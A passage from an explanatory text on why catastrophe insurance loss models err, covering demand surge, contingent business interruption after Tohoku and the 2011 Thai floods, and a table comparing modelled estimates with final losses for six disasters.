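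Swiss Re mainly blames outdated exposure data. Government incentives had encouraged Italians to put solar panels on their roofs, and many insurers did not know about the panels or had not allowed for the cost of replacing them. Reinsurers knew even less, because some insurers gave them no information about their exposure to hail and only a few supplied it by postal code. Some insurers had made a similar mistake in France, where they based their first estimates for the 2022 hailstorms, which cost $5.5 billion, on a 2014 event that had cost $1.4 billion.

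These failures are better evidence of problems in insurers' records than in catastrophe models, since CRESTA's first figure may not have come from a simulation. They still affected the price of reinsurance. Insurance Insider reported that the Italian insurer Unipol raised its hail loss significantly six months after the storms, very soon after renewing its reinsurance. Its reinsurers, who had agreed terms before they knew the higher figure, forced it to renegotiate.

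## Repair costs that rise with the size of the disaster: demand surge

The same damage can cost more to repair after a large disaster than after a small one, an effect called demand surge. This can happen even if insurers record every building correctly and nobody disputes a claim. Olsen and Porter (2011), in *What We Know about Demand Surge*, report that it can add 20% or more to the repair cost, but they found no standard definition of it and no generally accepted theory that predicts its size.

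### From damaged roofs to higher prices

Suppose a hurricane damages 50,000 roofs in a region whose roofers normally repair 10,000 a year. Some roofers work overtime at a higher rate. Contractors bring in crews from other states and pay for their travel and lodging. Until enough crews arrive, owners compete for the few available, and the price of each repair rises.

Wages account for most of the increase. AIR Worldwide's *AIR Demand Surge Function* (2020) tracks prices in Florida, where four hurricanes struck within 45 days in 2004. Labour costs rose sharply in the second half of that year, but the hurricanes had no significant effect on the price of lumber, roofing, drywall and carpet. It is much easier to bring in plywood from another state than to recruit and house workers from there. *Demand Surge Following Earthquakes* (Olsen, 2012) reports that material prices also held steady after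 the Northridge earthquake, because suppliers were competing.

Wages can rise sharply after a disaster. After an earthquake in 1886, unionised bricklayers in Charleston refused to work for less than $5 a day, 67% more than before, and other labourers could get more than double their old pay. Repair costs rise by a smaller percentage than wages because labour is only part of the bill. If labour makes up 60% of the cost of a repair, a 50% rise in wages adds 30% to the total.

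Contractors also increase their margins. A structural engineer told Olsen that after Northridge, some contractors bid perhaps twice what they would have bid in a competitive market. They had plenty of other work if the owner refused, and if the owner accepted, they could subcontract the job and keep part of the difference.

Delays then make the damage worse. Ellingson describes New Orleans houses where Katrina had torn open roofs and air-conditioning ducts. The owners had evacuated, so nobody dealt with the rainwater for two weeks in the summer heat. People also have to rent temporary housing for longer, and closed businesses lose more income. AIR Worldwide found that these costs rise with the size of the disaster much faster than building repair costs, while the cost of replacing contents hardly changes.

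### The wider category of loss amplification

RMS treats demand surge as one of four parts of "loss amplification". According to Ellingson, the others are damage that worsens while it awaits repair, looser checks on claims, and payments beyond the policy's terms. Insurers' leniency could raise the loss even if builders charged their normal prices.

The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 is an early example. Fire destroyed much of the city after the shaking, and standard policies covered fire but not earthquake damage. Olsen quotes a general manager of Munich Re, who said that competition had forced insurers to pay even where their policies excluded all direct and indirect earthquake losses. Insurers had also lost many of their records, so they could not always confirm that they had insured a building.

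AIR's demand surge factor covers only economic inflation, and its customers must add anything else by hand. Olsen and Porter (2009) point out in *State of the Art of Demand Surge Modeling* that other people use the term more broadly. The published percentages may therefore measure different things. Olsen cites a 35% rise in rebuilding costs after the 1989 earthquake in Newcastle, Australia, a 20% rise in the cost of settling claims after Northridge, and modelling firms' estimates of 10% to 40% for Katrina.

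None of these percentages is large enough to explain the worst misses. Without a 20% surge, Northridge would have cost insurers $10.4 billion instead of $12.5 billion, still more than four times PCS's first estimate.

### A multiplier that depends on the size of the loss

The standard way to model demand surge is to multiply each property's loss, before deductibles and limits, by a factor that Olsen puts between 1.0 and 1.6. The factor may depend on the industry's total loss, the region, the type of disaster or the type of property.

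AIR's demand surge factor stays at 1.0 for disasters with a total loss below $5 billion in the contiguous United States, on the assumption that local builders can cope. Just above $5 billion it rises quickly, because bringing in workers from elsewhere may not yet be worth the cost. With larger losses, higher wages attract those workers, so the factor rises more slowly and eventually levels off. *Impact Assessment of Natural Disasters on Reconstruction Costs* (Döhrmann, 2015) reproduces another formula, in which the factor rises with the logarithm of the statewide loss, so each doubling of the loss adds the same amount to the factor.

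AIR also counts other recent disasters in the same region. It adds all of the loss from an event within 30 days, 75% from one 30 to 60 days away, and smaller shares up to 180 days. A $4 billion hurricane would not trigger the demand surge factor by itself, but if it struck 45 days after a $6 billion one, the model would treat it as an $8.5 billion loss and apply the factor.

The table uses invented surge percentages to show how errors behave under a curve of this general shape. Each ratio is the final loss divided by the modelled loss.

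| Loss before surge ($ billion) | Surge | Final loss ($ billion) | Ratio if the model omits surge | Ratio if it assumes half the surge | Ratio if its loss before surge is half the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 18% | 23.6 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 2.15 |
| 40 | 25% | 50.0 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2.12 |
| 80 | 30% | 104.0 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 2.08 |

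An error in the surge factor grows with the size of the disaster. Omitting surge causes no error for the $5 billion storm but makes the estimate for the $80 billion storm too low by a factor of 1.3. An error in the hazard or vulnerability module can also make the surge factor wrong, because the model bases that factor on its own loss estimate. If the estimate is too low, the surge is usually too low as well. This effect is largest where the surge curve is steepest. For example, if the model calculates a loss of $5 billion for the $10 billion storm, it applies no surge.

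AIR Worldwide includes demand surge when it compares modelled losses with those from past disasters, and reports that the two compare well. But this tests only the combined effect of damage and surge. If a vulnerability curve gives 80% of the true damage and the model adds a 25% surge that never occurred, the total will be exactly right. The same model will underestimate losses by a fifth in every storm too small to trigger the surge. For losses beyond the 250-year return period, Kneuer notes that there is so little data that modellers have to extrapolate from smaller events, in which builders may have charged normal prices.

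### A reinsurance layer that goes from no loss to total loss

Reinsurers often cover a layer of loss, paying only the part between two amounts. Suppose they agree to pay up to $10 billion of the insurance industry's losses above $40 billion, and a hurricane causes $40 billion of insured damage at normal prices. The reinsurers would pay nothing at those prices, but if demand surge raises repair costs by 25%, the loss becomes $50 billion and they pay the full $10 billion.

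A 10% surge would cost them $4 billion and a 20% surge $8 billion. The modelling firms' estimates of the surge after Katrina ranged from 10% to 40%, which would use up anywhere from less than half of the layer to all of it. The same arithmetic applies to an insurer that bears 1% of the losses and buys $100 million of cover above $400 million. Fulcher and colleagues call calculations for this kind of reinsurance "highly geared", which makes it more important to understand the model's uncertainty. A 25% error in the total loss is modest for a catastrophe model, but it can change the claim on this layer from zero to the maximum.

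### Measuring the surge

Researchers have to estimate what roofers would have charged if the hurricane had missed, because nobody can observe it. Olsen and Porter (2011), in *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices*, priced fixed sets of repairs, such as roofing, glazing and carpets, in July and again in January for 52 cities on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts over nine hurricane seasons. They related the change in price to the strongest wind at each city, the number of storms that passed within 200 kilometres, and price changes earlier in the year.

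Their best models predict increases of 1% to 25% for homes, give or take 10 percentage points, and 0.5% to 15% for commercial buildings, give or take 8. The models explain about half the variation. Labour again drove the changes. But Olsen reports that prices also rose or fell by up to 20% where there was no tropical storm or only light wind. A 20% rise after a disaster, like the one insurers reported after Northridge, is therefore weak evidence of demand surge unless we also know how prices changed elsewhere at the time.

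A German group made that comparison directly. Döhrmann defines the surge at time t after the disaster as:

surge = (price at t / price at the start, in the damaged region) − (the same ratio in an undamaged region)

If wages rise by 30% in the damaged region and 10% in the comparison region, the surge is 20 percentage points. An insurer that pays for repairs over two years bears an amount between the average surge over that period and its peak, so the peak can overstate the insurer's cost. Döhrmann found that local rebuilding prices rose by as much as 60% in individual cases, but that figure is the total increase from the pre-disaster level.

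Hibbeln, Gürtler and Döhrmann (2017), in *Insured Loss Inflation*, fitted a model that explained more than 75% of the variation in surge across 192 American disasters. An earlier version, Döhrmann, Gürtler and Hibbeln's *An econometric analysis of the demand surge effect* (2013), found larger surges when there was more repair work, when other disasters struck nearby at about the same time, when insurers received more claims, and when the construction sector was already growing. Spare construction capacity reduced the surge. *Arising from the Ruins*, which analysed 9,009 disaster records from 2002 to 2010, found that wages surged by up to 50%, and surged more where they had been lower than in neighbouring regions.

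*An adaptive regional input-output model* (Hallegatte, 2008) instead simulated Louisiana's whole economy after Katrina. An input-output model tracks what each industry buys from the others, so it can follow a shortage from one industry to the next. Hallegatte added limits on production and allowed the economy to adapt. In the simulations, total losses were twice direct losses when direct losses exceeded $200 billion. The results depended most on how far the construction sector could expand and how quickly the economy could adapt. The total includes economic losses beyond the repair bill, so an insurer could not use the doubling as a surge factor, but the results support the view that construction capacity matters.

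### Where the evidence conflicts

Katrina is hard to fit to any curve that depends only on the size of the loss. Hibbeln and colleagues cite Munich Re's estimate of an average surge of 30% to 40% in the affected construction trades. But AIR Worldwide found that labour prices in Louisiana and Mississippi did not rise as much in the second half of 2005 as it might have expected. It attributes this mainly to slow rebuilding in New Orleans, where flooding, displacement and disputes over insurance cover spread the work over a much longer period. Florida's wages had risen sharply a year earlier, after hurricanes that together cost far less. Slow rebuilding may hold wages down, but it also means that owners pay rent for longer and unrepaired houses deteriorate further.

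Researchers and practitioners also disagree about what happens when prices are already high. Kneuer expected an unusually large surge after Katrina, partly because some of the inflation from the 2004 hurricanes remained. But Döhrmann and colleagues found that earlier wage increases reduced the surge after very severe disasters. *Arising from the Ruins* suggests that high wages have already drawn in workers from nearby, and that any further rise attracts a larger group from further away. The two views are partly compatible, since a growing construction sector increases the surge even though high wages reduce it. A curve based only on loss leaves out both effects, and an insurer would need to know which is stronger to forecast the next surge.

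The number of disasters in these studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Few of the 192 or 9,009 disasters can have been large enough to use up a region's supply of builders. The German group's prices go back only to 2002, and AIR lists only Andrew, Northridge and the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 as its chief data points. In Olsen and Porter's study, most of the uncertainty came from differences between years and regions, so prices from another 50 cities in the same nine seasons would add little.

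### Demand surge during general inflation

Building costs rose quickly in 2021, even where there had been no disaster. According to Adjusters International's *Avoiding A Double Disaster*, American construction wages rose by 5.8% in the year to September 2021, compared with a ten-year average of 2.2%. Lumber, plywood and sheet metal rose by a quarter to a third. This pattern suggests a cause other than demand surge, which mainly affects wages and stays near the damage. Milliman's *A tale of two catastrophes* notes that property insurers had seen such shortages before, but not usually across the whole country.

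When floods struck Germany in July 2021, residential construction already cost 12% more than a year earlier. Hanson (2021), writing for AIR, would have expected the floods to have little or no effect on the construction labour market in an economy without a pandemic, because there was not much repair work per builder. Comparing flooded towns with undamaged ones can, in principle, separate demand surge from other inflation. If costs rose by 12% in undamaged towns and by 20% in flooded ones, for example, the surge would be 8 percentage points. But if builders left the undamaged towns to work in the flooded ones, prices would rise in both, and the comparison would understate the surge. A more distant region would avoid this problem, though its economy might differ in other ways.

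It is often impossible to separate demand surge from inflation and underinsurance in a single claim. Allianz's *Replacement costs more, replacement takes longer* describes a commercial property destroyed in the 2021 Colorado wildfires that cost almost twice its declared value to rebuild, and Allianz blames all three. General inflation of 20%, a surge of 25% and a declared value at 75% of the true value would together make the cost twice the declared value. So would 10% inflation, a 10% surge and a declared value at about 60% of the true value. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to demand surge would expect the gap to disappear once builders caught up, and would leave the recorded values too low for the next fire.

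In 2020, AIR had no surge curves for countries outside the United States, so customers there could apply the American curve or supply their own. AIR Worldwide's *Demand Surge Perspective on European Extratropical Cyclones* (2021) announced a global model that would also include other sources of loss inflation. Verisk has since introduced a global demand surge model with a separate calibration for Europe. Its software also lets customers draw their own curves for particular regions, according to Verisk's *Demand surge*, so two insurers with identical buildings can get different loss estimates for the same storm.

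## Losses that travel through suppliers: contingent business interruption

Demand surge raises the cost of damage that a catastrophe model has already counted. Contingent business interruption is harder to count because the firm making the claim is undamaged. It has lost income because a supplier or customer stopped operating, whereas ordinary business interruption is income a firm loses because of damage to its own premises.

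### Twenty undamaged customers

A catastrophe model adds up losses site by site, and modellers can include ordinary business interruption. Tabucchi and Grossi explain that RMS has curves for loss of use as well as for damage to buildings and contents, so a factory that shakes hard enough also loses income in the model. But a car plant on another continent doesn't shake, so its modelled loss is zero. Even with a better map of the shaking, the model would not connect the plant to the factory that makes its parts.

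Suppose an earthquake closes a parts plant for three months, and 20 customers each lose $100 million of income a month. Together they lose 20 × 3 × $100 million, or $6 billion. If the plant costs $300 million to repair, a model that covers only damage to the plant will include less than 5% of the combined repair costs and lost income, even if its damage estimate is exactly right.

Insurers would pay only part of the $6 billion. According to RMS, the broadest policies cover a stoppage at any supplier, while others cover only the suppliers they name. Cover generally starts after a waiting period, such as 14 days. The table applies such terms to the 20 customers, using invented numbers of policies and a limit of $100 million per customer.

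| Step | Customers | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 20 | 6.0 |
| Customers with contingent business interruption cover | 12 | 3.6 |
| Policies that include this supplier | 8 | 2.4 |
| After a 14-day waiting period | 8 | 2.0 |
| After the limit | 8 | 0.8 |

Insurers pay 13% of the $6 billion in lost income, or about $0.8 billion. If the plant reopens after one month instead of three, the lost income falls by two-thirds, to $2 billion, but the insured loss only halves, to about $0.4 billion, because the policy limit no longer reduces the payout. An insurer needs to know how long the stoppage will last and what each policy covers.

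A customer can protect itself by buying from two suppliers, but this fails if both need a chip from the same damaged plant. This is another common-cause failure, and the customer may not learn that the suppliers share a source until both stop delivering.

### Supply chains after the Tohoku earthquake

The best-known bottleneck in 2011 was a plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo, where Renesas Electronics made microcontrollers, the chips that control car engines and brakes. The earthquake stopped production there for nearly three months, and carmakers far from the damage ran short of chips. RMS found that factories with clean rooms were the most vulnerable industrial sites, because shaking contaminates the rooms and specialised machines are difficult to realign or replace. Such a factory can close for months even if the building survives.

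By April, Toyota had announced closures at all its North American factories, and General Motors had temporarily shut a plant in Louisiana. EQECAT had told clients in March that it did not model these losses. RMS made an allowance for them but called them the most uncertain part of its estimate. It expected few claims if production restarted soon, but substantial claims, mostly from outside Japan, if factories in the region stayed shut through June and recovered only partly over the next three months. A year later, Tabucchi and Grossi still described business interruption and contingent business interruption as "the biggest unknowns".

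Economists have measured the wider disruption more successfully than insurers have measured the claims. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records from a Japanese credit-reporting agency, which asks firms to list their main suppliers and customers. Their sample included 750,237 firms, 20,861 of them with headquarters in the disaster area. They counted the supply links between that area and each of the other firms, and excluded firms based in the four worst-hit prefectures. They then compared changes in sales growth at closer firms with those at firms at least five links away.

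| Link to firms in the disaster area | Effect on sales growth in the following year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | −3.8 |
| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Suppliers | −3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |

These firms had grown at about the same rate as the comparison group in the year before the earthquake. When Carvalho and colleagues shuffled the supply links at random, the effect almost disappeared. With the real links, the effect also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power shortage, so blackouts cannot explain it. But some of the apparent spread may be direct damage, because the data includes only each firm's headquarters address. Among firms with a single plant, the effect on direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points.

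To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues modeled firms that buy inputs from one another, some of which lose part of their capital in the disaster. The model implies that the earthquake reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points. This result is less certain than the sales comparison because the model assumes that every firm in the area lost 32.5% of its capital, while government damage estimates implied losses from 22% to 43%.

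The difference of 0.26 points roughly measures the disruption that spread through suppliers. Tabucchi and Grossi equate $200–300 billion with 4–5% of Japan's output, so 0.26% of output is about $13–16 billion. RMS estimated all commercial and industrial insurance claims, including physical damage, at only $5.5–9.0 billion. The output figure excludes lost production abroad and includes wages as well as profits, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that insurers bore a small part of the disruption.

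Waiting periods help to explain why. A 3.8% fall in a year's sales equals about 14 days without sales. If the average customer had lost those sales in one continuous stoppage, a policy with a 14-day waiting period would have paid nothing. Most claims would have to come from firms that lost much more than average.

For the same reason, leaving out these claims probably had little effect on the accuracy of the industry-wide estimates for Tohoku. Even if the claims made up half of RMS's commercial and industrial figure, they would be only about 13% of its total. An insurer that covered one of the affected carmakers could have had a much larger error in its own estimate.

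### The Thai floods of 2011

Seven months after the earthquake, floodwater from the Chao Phraya river entered seven industrial estates north of Bangkok. The estates contained more than 800 factories, according to AIR Worldwide, and the water in them rose to about 3 metres. The floods killed more than 800 people across Thailand.

Thailand supplied about a quarter of the world's hard disk drives, and the shortage after the 2011 floods nearly doubled their price, according to Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand’s devastating 2011 floods*. Guy Carpenter's *Thailand Flood 2011 One Year Retrospective* (2012) reports that Honda's main Thai factory flooded, which is ordinary business interruption, while Toyota's Thai factories stayed dry but stopped for lack of parts. In about five weeks Toyota lost production of 87,000 vehicles in Thailand and another 40,000 in Japan. Even a flood model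 with the correct water depth at every factory would have assigned no loss to Toyota's plants.

Few insurers even had a model of Thailand's flood hazard. Guy Carpenter had built one for the lower Chao Phraya basin in 2008, so Lloyd's slightly overstated the gap when it said, in an analysis that Insurance Journal summarised in October 2012, that nobody had modelled the hazard. The broker reports that its model gave satisfactory results for the 2011 floods and had correctly shown that the area around one of Bangkok's airports could flood, but Guy Carpenter does not compare modelled losses with claims.

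Adityam Krovvidi, who led catastrophe modelling in the region for the broker Aon Benfield, explained that Thailand had had no major flood loss to draw insurers' attention. "We were simply fooled by historical experience," he said. But the river had flooded severely in 1942 and 1995. Guy Carpenter used water levels measured since 1831 to estimate a return period of about 100 years for the first flood and 50 years for the second. In 1995, dykes kept the water out of the industrial estates, none of which had flooded in 40 years. An insurer that relied on claims would therefore have seen no danger, even though the river flooded severely every few decades.

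Rainfall alone was also a poor guide to flooding. The 2011 rainy season brought 124% of the usual rain, but the river carried 232% of its usual volume at Nakhon Sawan, upstream of the estates. Evaporation removes roughly the same amount of water each year, so most of the extra rain ends up in the river. Suppose 100 units of rain usually fall and 70 evaporate, leaving 30 for the river. With 124 units of rain, the river receives 54, or 180% of its usual volume. The rest of the increase must have other causes, such as ground that was already wet. AIR Worldwide points out that some of Thailand's wettest years brought no severe flood.

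Insurers had also misjudged how much property they covered in Thailand. Japanese companies had moved production there partly to reduce their exposure to disasters at home, and some moved more after the Tohoku earthquake. Their Japanese insurers often also covered the Thai factories. Lloyd's reported that the floods cost Japan's three largest property insurers more than the earthquake had. A model could correctly treat Japanese earthquakes and Thai floods as independent and still miss that the earthquake increased the amount of property exposed to the floods.

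### How the Thai loss estimate grew

Early estimates of the insured loss differed widely. The Thai regulator estimated $4.95 billion, while the reinsurance broker JLT Re's upper figure was $13 billion (Artemis, *Insured losses from flooding in Thailand could be up to $13 billion*). Swiss Re then estimated $8–11 billion (ProgramBusiness, *Swiss Re estimates claims costs from Thailand flood at 600m*), and two months later raised its estimate to $12 billion (Bevere, Enz and colleagues, 2012, *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2011*).

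By April 2012, AIR Worldwide put losses from the Thai floods at $15–20 billion. Post's *Guy Carpenter probes causes of Thailand flood losses* repeats that range, and The Insurance Insider's *Thai loss moves closer to $20bn* favours the top end. Lloyd's was still citing $12 billion in October 2012. The table shows both ends of AIR's range because there is no agreed final figure.

| Estimate | Insured loss ($ billion) | Ratio if the final loss was $15 billion | Ratio if it was $20 billion |
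|---|---|---|---|
| Thai regulator, during the floods | 4.95 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| JLT Re's upper figure, during the floods | 13 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Swiss Re, late 2011 | 8–11 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Swiss Re, February 2012 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

These ratios measure loss creep rather than the accuracy of a catastrophe model, because the estimates seem to have come mostly from exposure data and early claims.

The Insurance Insider's *Optimistic BI assumptions behind Thai loss creep* attributes much of the growth in loss estimates in early 2012 to assumptions that factories would reopen sooner than they did. If an insurer expects a factory to close for two months and it closes for four, the income claim is roughly double what the insurer expected, even with no new damage. Floodwater had stayed in the industrial estates for weeks and ruined specialised machines. According to Guy Carpenter, just over 80% of the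 factories there had fully or partly reopened by September 2012, almost a year after the water arrived.

Nobody seems to have published how much of the total came from undamaged firms. In a statement reproduced by ProgramBusiness, Munich Re called the share of contingent business interruption "not yet clear". The rating agency A. M. Best, quoted by Asia Insurance Review, also blamed the complexity of such claims for how long insurers took to establish the loss. Total cover in the seven estates was about $20 billion, so a final loss of $15–20 billion would have used up at least three-quarters of it if all the loss had occurred there. Some of the loss probably came from factories elsewhere in Thailand and from customers abroad, but the published totals don't show how much came from each.

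The World Bank put the economic loss at $45.7 billion, so insurance covered roughly a third to two-fifths of it, compared with about a sixth of the loss from the Tohoku earthquake. Large companies in the Thai estates generally had flood and business interruption cover, but only about 1% of homeowners and small businesses bought flood insurance.

### Mapping suppliers

In April 2012, AIR Worldwide described a way to connect a company's suppliers to a catastrophe model. Analysts had usually simulated the shutdown of one supplier at a time and traced the effect on the company. AIR instead simulated disasters across all the suppliers' sites at once, so several could close together or lose only part of their output.

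Testing supplier closures one at a time can miss the loss when backup suppliers close together. Suppose a company buys the same part from two factories beside one river, and either could meet its needs alone. Closing either factory by itself causes no loss. But if a flood closes both for two months once in 50 years, and the company loses $100 million a month, it loses $200 million in the year of the flood, which averages $4 million a year.

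Carvalho and colleagues ran a similar simulation for a whole country, combining their supplier network with earthquake hazard maps of the Tokai region in central Japan. An earthquake that damaged only the areas with at least a 50% chance of very strong shaking within 30 years would reduce economic growth by 0.48 percentage points. Extending the damage to areas with at least a 10% chance would raise this to 2.17 points. These figures estimate lost output, not insurance claims, and any errors in the hazard maps would affect them.

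Even this unusually detailed network shows only whether two firms trade, not how much, and it leaves out foreign suppliers and customers. The value of a trade may not show its importance either, since the lack of a cheap chip can stop a car factory. Firms also need time to replace missing inputs. Carvalho and colleagues found that firms could partly substitute one input for another over a year, but they cite a study of Japanese companies' American subsidiaries that found much less substitution over a quarter. Most of an income claim may build up in the first months after a disruption.

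An insurer usually knows less about its customers' suppliers than about the buildings it covers. Allianz's *Looking back at an extraordinary natcat year 2011* notes that insurers should find it relatively straightforward to learn where those buildings are. A policy that covers all of a customer's suppliers without listing them doesn't tell the insurer where the suppliers are. The insurer can still cap the payment on each policy, but if it has 50 policies with limits of $100 million each, it needs to know whether damage to one factory could trigger claims on all 50.

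Companies can find out more about their suppliers and reduce these losses themselves. Nissan strengthened its supply chain after the Tohoku earthquake, and when the Thai floods hit about 120 of its suppliers, it found substitute parts elsewhere. Guy Carpenter reports that Nissan's production in North America, Europe and China was unaffected, while Toyota had to cut production in North America. The two companies may not have depended equally on the flooded factories, so the comparison is only suggestive. Munich Re said it would give more weight to these backup arrangements when pricing contingent business interruption cover.

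Contract wording remained a problem when Thailand flooded again in November 2025. Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues, writing for a law firm, advised insurers to review their contingent business interruption terms and prepare for substantial disputes over uninsured losses. They also noted ambiguity in clauses that cover a business when people cannot reach it. The worst flooding was in the south, far from the industrial estates that flooded in 2011, so the higher peak rainfall (639 millimetres, compared with 428 in 2011) is little help in estimating the likely supply-chain loss. That loss depends on which factories closed and which companies needed their parts.

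## How large the errors are, taken together

The modelled estimates for Andrew, Tohoku and Katrina were too low by factors of 1.2 to about 3. Disasters often become well known because the estimates were wrong, so these cases are a poor guide to the usual error. Two reinsurance brokers have compared estimates with final losses for larger groups of disasters.

### What the brokers found

In July 2018, JLT Re compared modelling firms' post-event estimates with the final losses from about 15 Atlantic hurricanes since 2004. Sheehan (2018), in *Cat models do not account for complex hurricane risks*, quotes JLT Re's head of analytics describing "an overriding trend towards significant loss underestimation". The large hurricanes of 2017 were exceptions. Business Insurance's *Cat loss estimate models being given more scrutiny* reports that neither AIR nor RMS underestimated Irma, although Irma's final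 loss was still uncertain.

The size of the errors depended on the type of storm. According to Artemis' *Risk models challenged in estimating complex hurricanes losses*, the firms did fairly well on wind storms with moderate losses, wherever they came ashore, but their estimates for Katrina, Ike and Sandy were too low. Causes of loss that the models left out accounted for a significant share, and possibly most, of the cost of those three storms. If they accounted for half, a model that got everything else right would still have estimated only half the total loss. Lerner, in *USA*, quotes an RMS manager who noted that the results were worse for hurricanes with a larger share of water damage.

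Part of this pattern would appear even if the estimates were unbiased, because a group of storms chosen for their high final losses will always contain too many underestimates. Suppose a firm estimates $20 billion for each of 100 storms, and half of them cost $14 billion and half $28 billion. If we look only at the storms that cost more than $25 billion, the firm underestimated every one by a factor of 1.4. This effect probably doesn't explain all of JLT Re's result, because the firms estimated moderate losses about right instead of too high, and water is a plausible cause of the difference.

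In 2019, Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* similarly found that underestimates outnumber overestimates worldwide. This is true even of AIR's and RMS's estimates for American hurricanes, with which they have the most experience. Omissions such as landslides, yachts and infrastructure explain some of the bias, but Guy Carpenter thinks other causes are more persistent.

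In the first week or two after a storm, measurements of wind and water are sparse and conflicting. Surveyors cannot enter some sites, and they easily miss damage inside buildings. Insurers can look up the most similar storm in the event set, but Guy Carpenter warns that it may be quite different from the real one, because firms keep their event sets small enough to run quickly.

Guy Carpenter points out that no model update can remove these limits. But firms can allow for hidden damage in advance, as they can for late claims, so persistent underestimation suggests they have not allowed enough.

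### Fourteen estimates for six disasters

The table below gives one estimate per firm for each disaster, covering Andrew, Katrina, Tohoku, Irma and two more recent disasters. Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, and the Palisades and Eaton fires burned parts of Los Angeles in January 2025. KCC is Karen Clark's present firm, and CoreLogic is a property data company. The ratio uses the midpoint of each estimate's range, except for RMS's estimate for Ian, where it uses the firm's stated best estimate of $67 billion.

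| Disaster | Firm and date | Estimate ($ billion) | Later loss figure ($ billion) | Ratio | Same scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew | AIR, August 1992 | 13 | 15.5 | 1.2 | Roughly |
| Katrina | EQECAT, by 2 September 2005 | 9–17 | 41 | 3.2 | No, nominally wind only |
| Katrina | AIR, by 2 September 2005 | 12–26 | 41 | 2.2 | No, nominally wind only |
| Katrina | RMS, 2 September 2005 | 20–35 | 41 | 1.5 | No, omits the New Orleans flood |
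| Tohoku | AIR, March 2011 | 15–35 | 35 | 1.4 | No, omits the tsunami |
| Tohoku | EQECAT, 2011 | 12–25 | 35 | 1.9 | Unclear |
| Tohoku | RMS, 11 April 2011 | 21–34 | 35 | 1.3 | Roughly |
| Irma | AIR, September 2017 | 25–35 | 30 | 1.0 | Unclear |
| Ian | KCC, 30 September 2022 | 63 | 57.5 | 0.9 | Roughly |
| Ian | Verisk, 3 October 2022 | 42–57 | 57.5 | 1.2 | No, omits litigation |
| Ian | CoreLogic, 6 October 2022 | 31–53 | 57.5 | 1.4 | No, omits demand surge |
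| Ian | RMS, 7 October 2022 | 53–74 | 57.5 | 0.9 | Roughly |
| Los Angeles fires | KCC, early 2025 | 28 | 28 | 1.0 | Roughly |
| Los Angeles fires | Verisk, January 2025 | 28–35 | 28 | 0.9 | No, omits smoke damage |

The estimates for Ian, which come from a list by Carrier Management, differ in scope almost as much as those for Katrina did. Verisk (2022) warned that litigation and other items it had excluded could raise the total above $60 billion, while RMS included litigation and inflation in its figure, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Range of Insured Losses From Ian $53-$74B, ‘Best Estimate’ of $67B* (2022).

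The $57.5 billion figure for Ian is the midpoint of Swiss Re's end-2022 range of $50–65 billion, cited in *ILS Losses 2022* (Lane and Beckwith, 2023). At about that time, PCS raised its total by 16% to $47.4 billion in its second survey, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Hurricane Ian the gravity defying Florida loss*. Using that lower total would reduce the four ratios to between 0.7 and 1.1, but PCS was still early in a count that can take years. Insurance Insider ILS also quotes a reinsurer who said the early modelled losses had led people to set aside too much for nationwide insurers' claims.

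The figure for the Los Angeles fires is even less certain. Risk & Insurance's *Claim Volumes Fell Across Most Lines in 2025* (2026) attributes the $28 billion to a Verisk analysis of claims data. That figure equals KCC's estimate and the bottom of Verisk's own range, so it may not be independent of the estimates it is supposed to check. The California Department of Insurance's *$22.4 Billion in Insurance Payments are Leading Source of Multifaceted Recovery* (2026) reports that insurers had paid $22.4 billion by November 2025. The payments listed in the department's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026) total $23.9 billion by March 2026, so the insured loss is at least that large. At the high end, Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) implies an insured loss of $32–46 billion, based on an economic loss of $53–65 billion and an insured share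 of 60–70%.

The two modelled estimates for the fires also covered different losses. Insurance Insider's *KCC estimates LA wildfire insured loss at $28bn* notes that KCC included smoke damage and evacuees' living expenses. Verisk left out smoke and, according to Carrier Management (2025), did not explicitly include cover for rebuilding to current codes or above the insured limit. Even so, Verisk's midpoint was higher than KCC's figure. *Industry insured losses for Los Angeles wildfires* (Scott, Alvarado and Quiñonez, 2025) used state records of damage to individual buildings to estimate losses of $25.2–39.4 billion, so a damage survey could give an answer similar to the models'.

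### The typical error and its spread

The median ratio of the 14 estimates is 1.2, and the geometric mean is 1.3 (a mean natural logarithm of 0.27). The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.37, or a factor of about 1.45. Ten of the 14 ratios lie within that factor of the geometric mean, between 0.9 and 1.9.

The median changes little when the table uses different figures. Using either RMS's later Katrina estimate of $40–60 billion or PCS's figure for Ian leaves it at 1.2, and using both lowers it to 1.1. The spread depends heavily on Katrina. Without that storm, the median is still 1.2, but the standard deviation falls to a factor of about 1.3.

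Different firms' estimates for the same disaster are not independent, because they rely on much the same measurements. Counting each disaster once, using the median of its ratios, gives an overall median of 1.1. Even if these six disasters were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average ratio would run from about 0.9 to 1.7. The table is therefore consistent with either a substantial bias towards low estimates or no bias.

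The six events in the table are not a random sample. All cost at least $15 billion, and the first three are included because people have written at length about what went wrong. The table leaves out the moderate wind storms that JLT Re found the firms had estimated well. People may also forget overestimates, such as an announced estimate of $30 billion for a storm that cost insurers $5 billion. The usual bias is therefore probably smaller than in the table.

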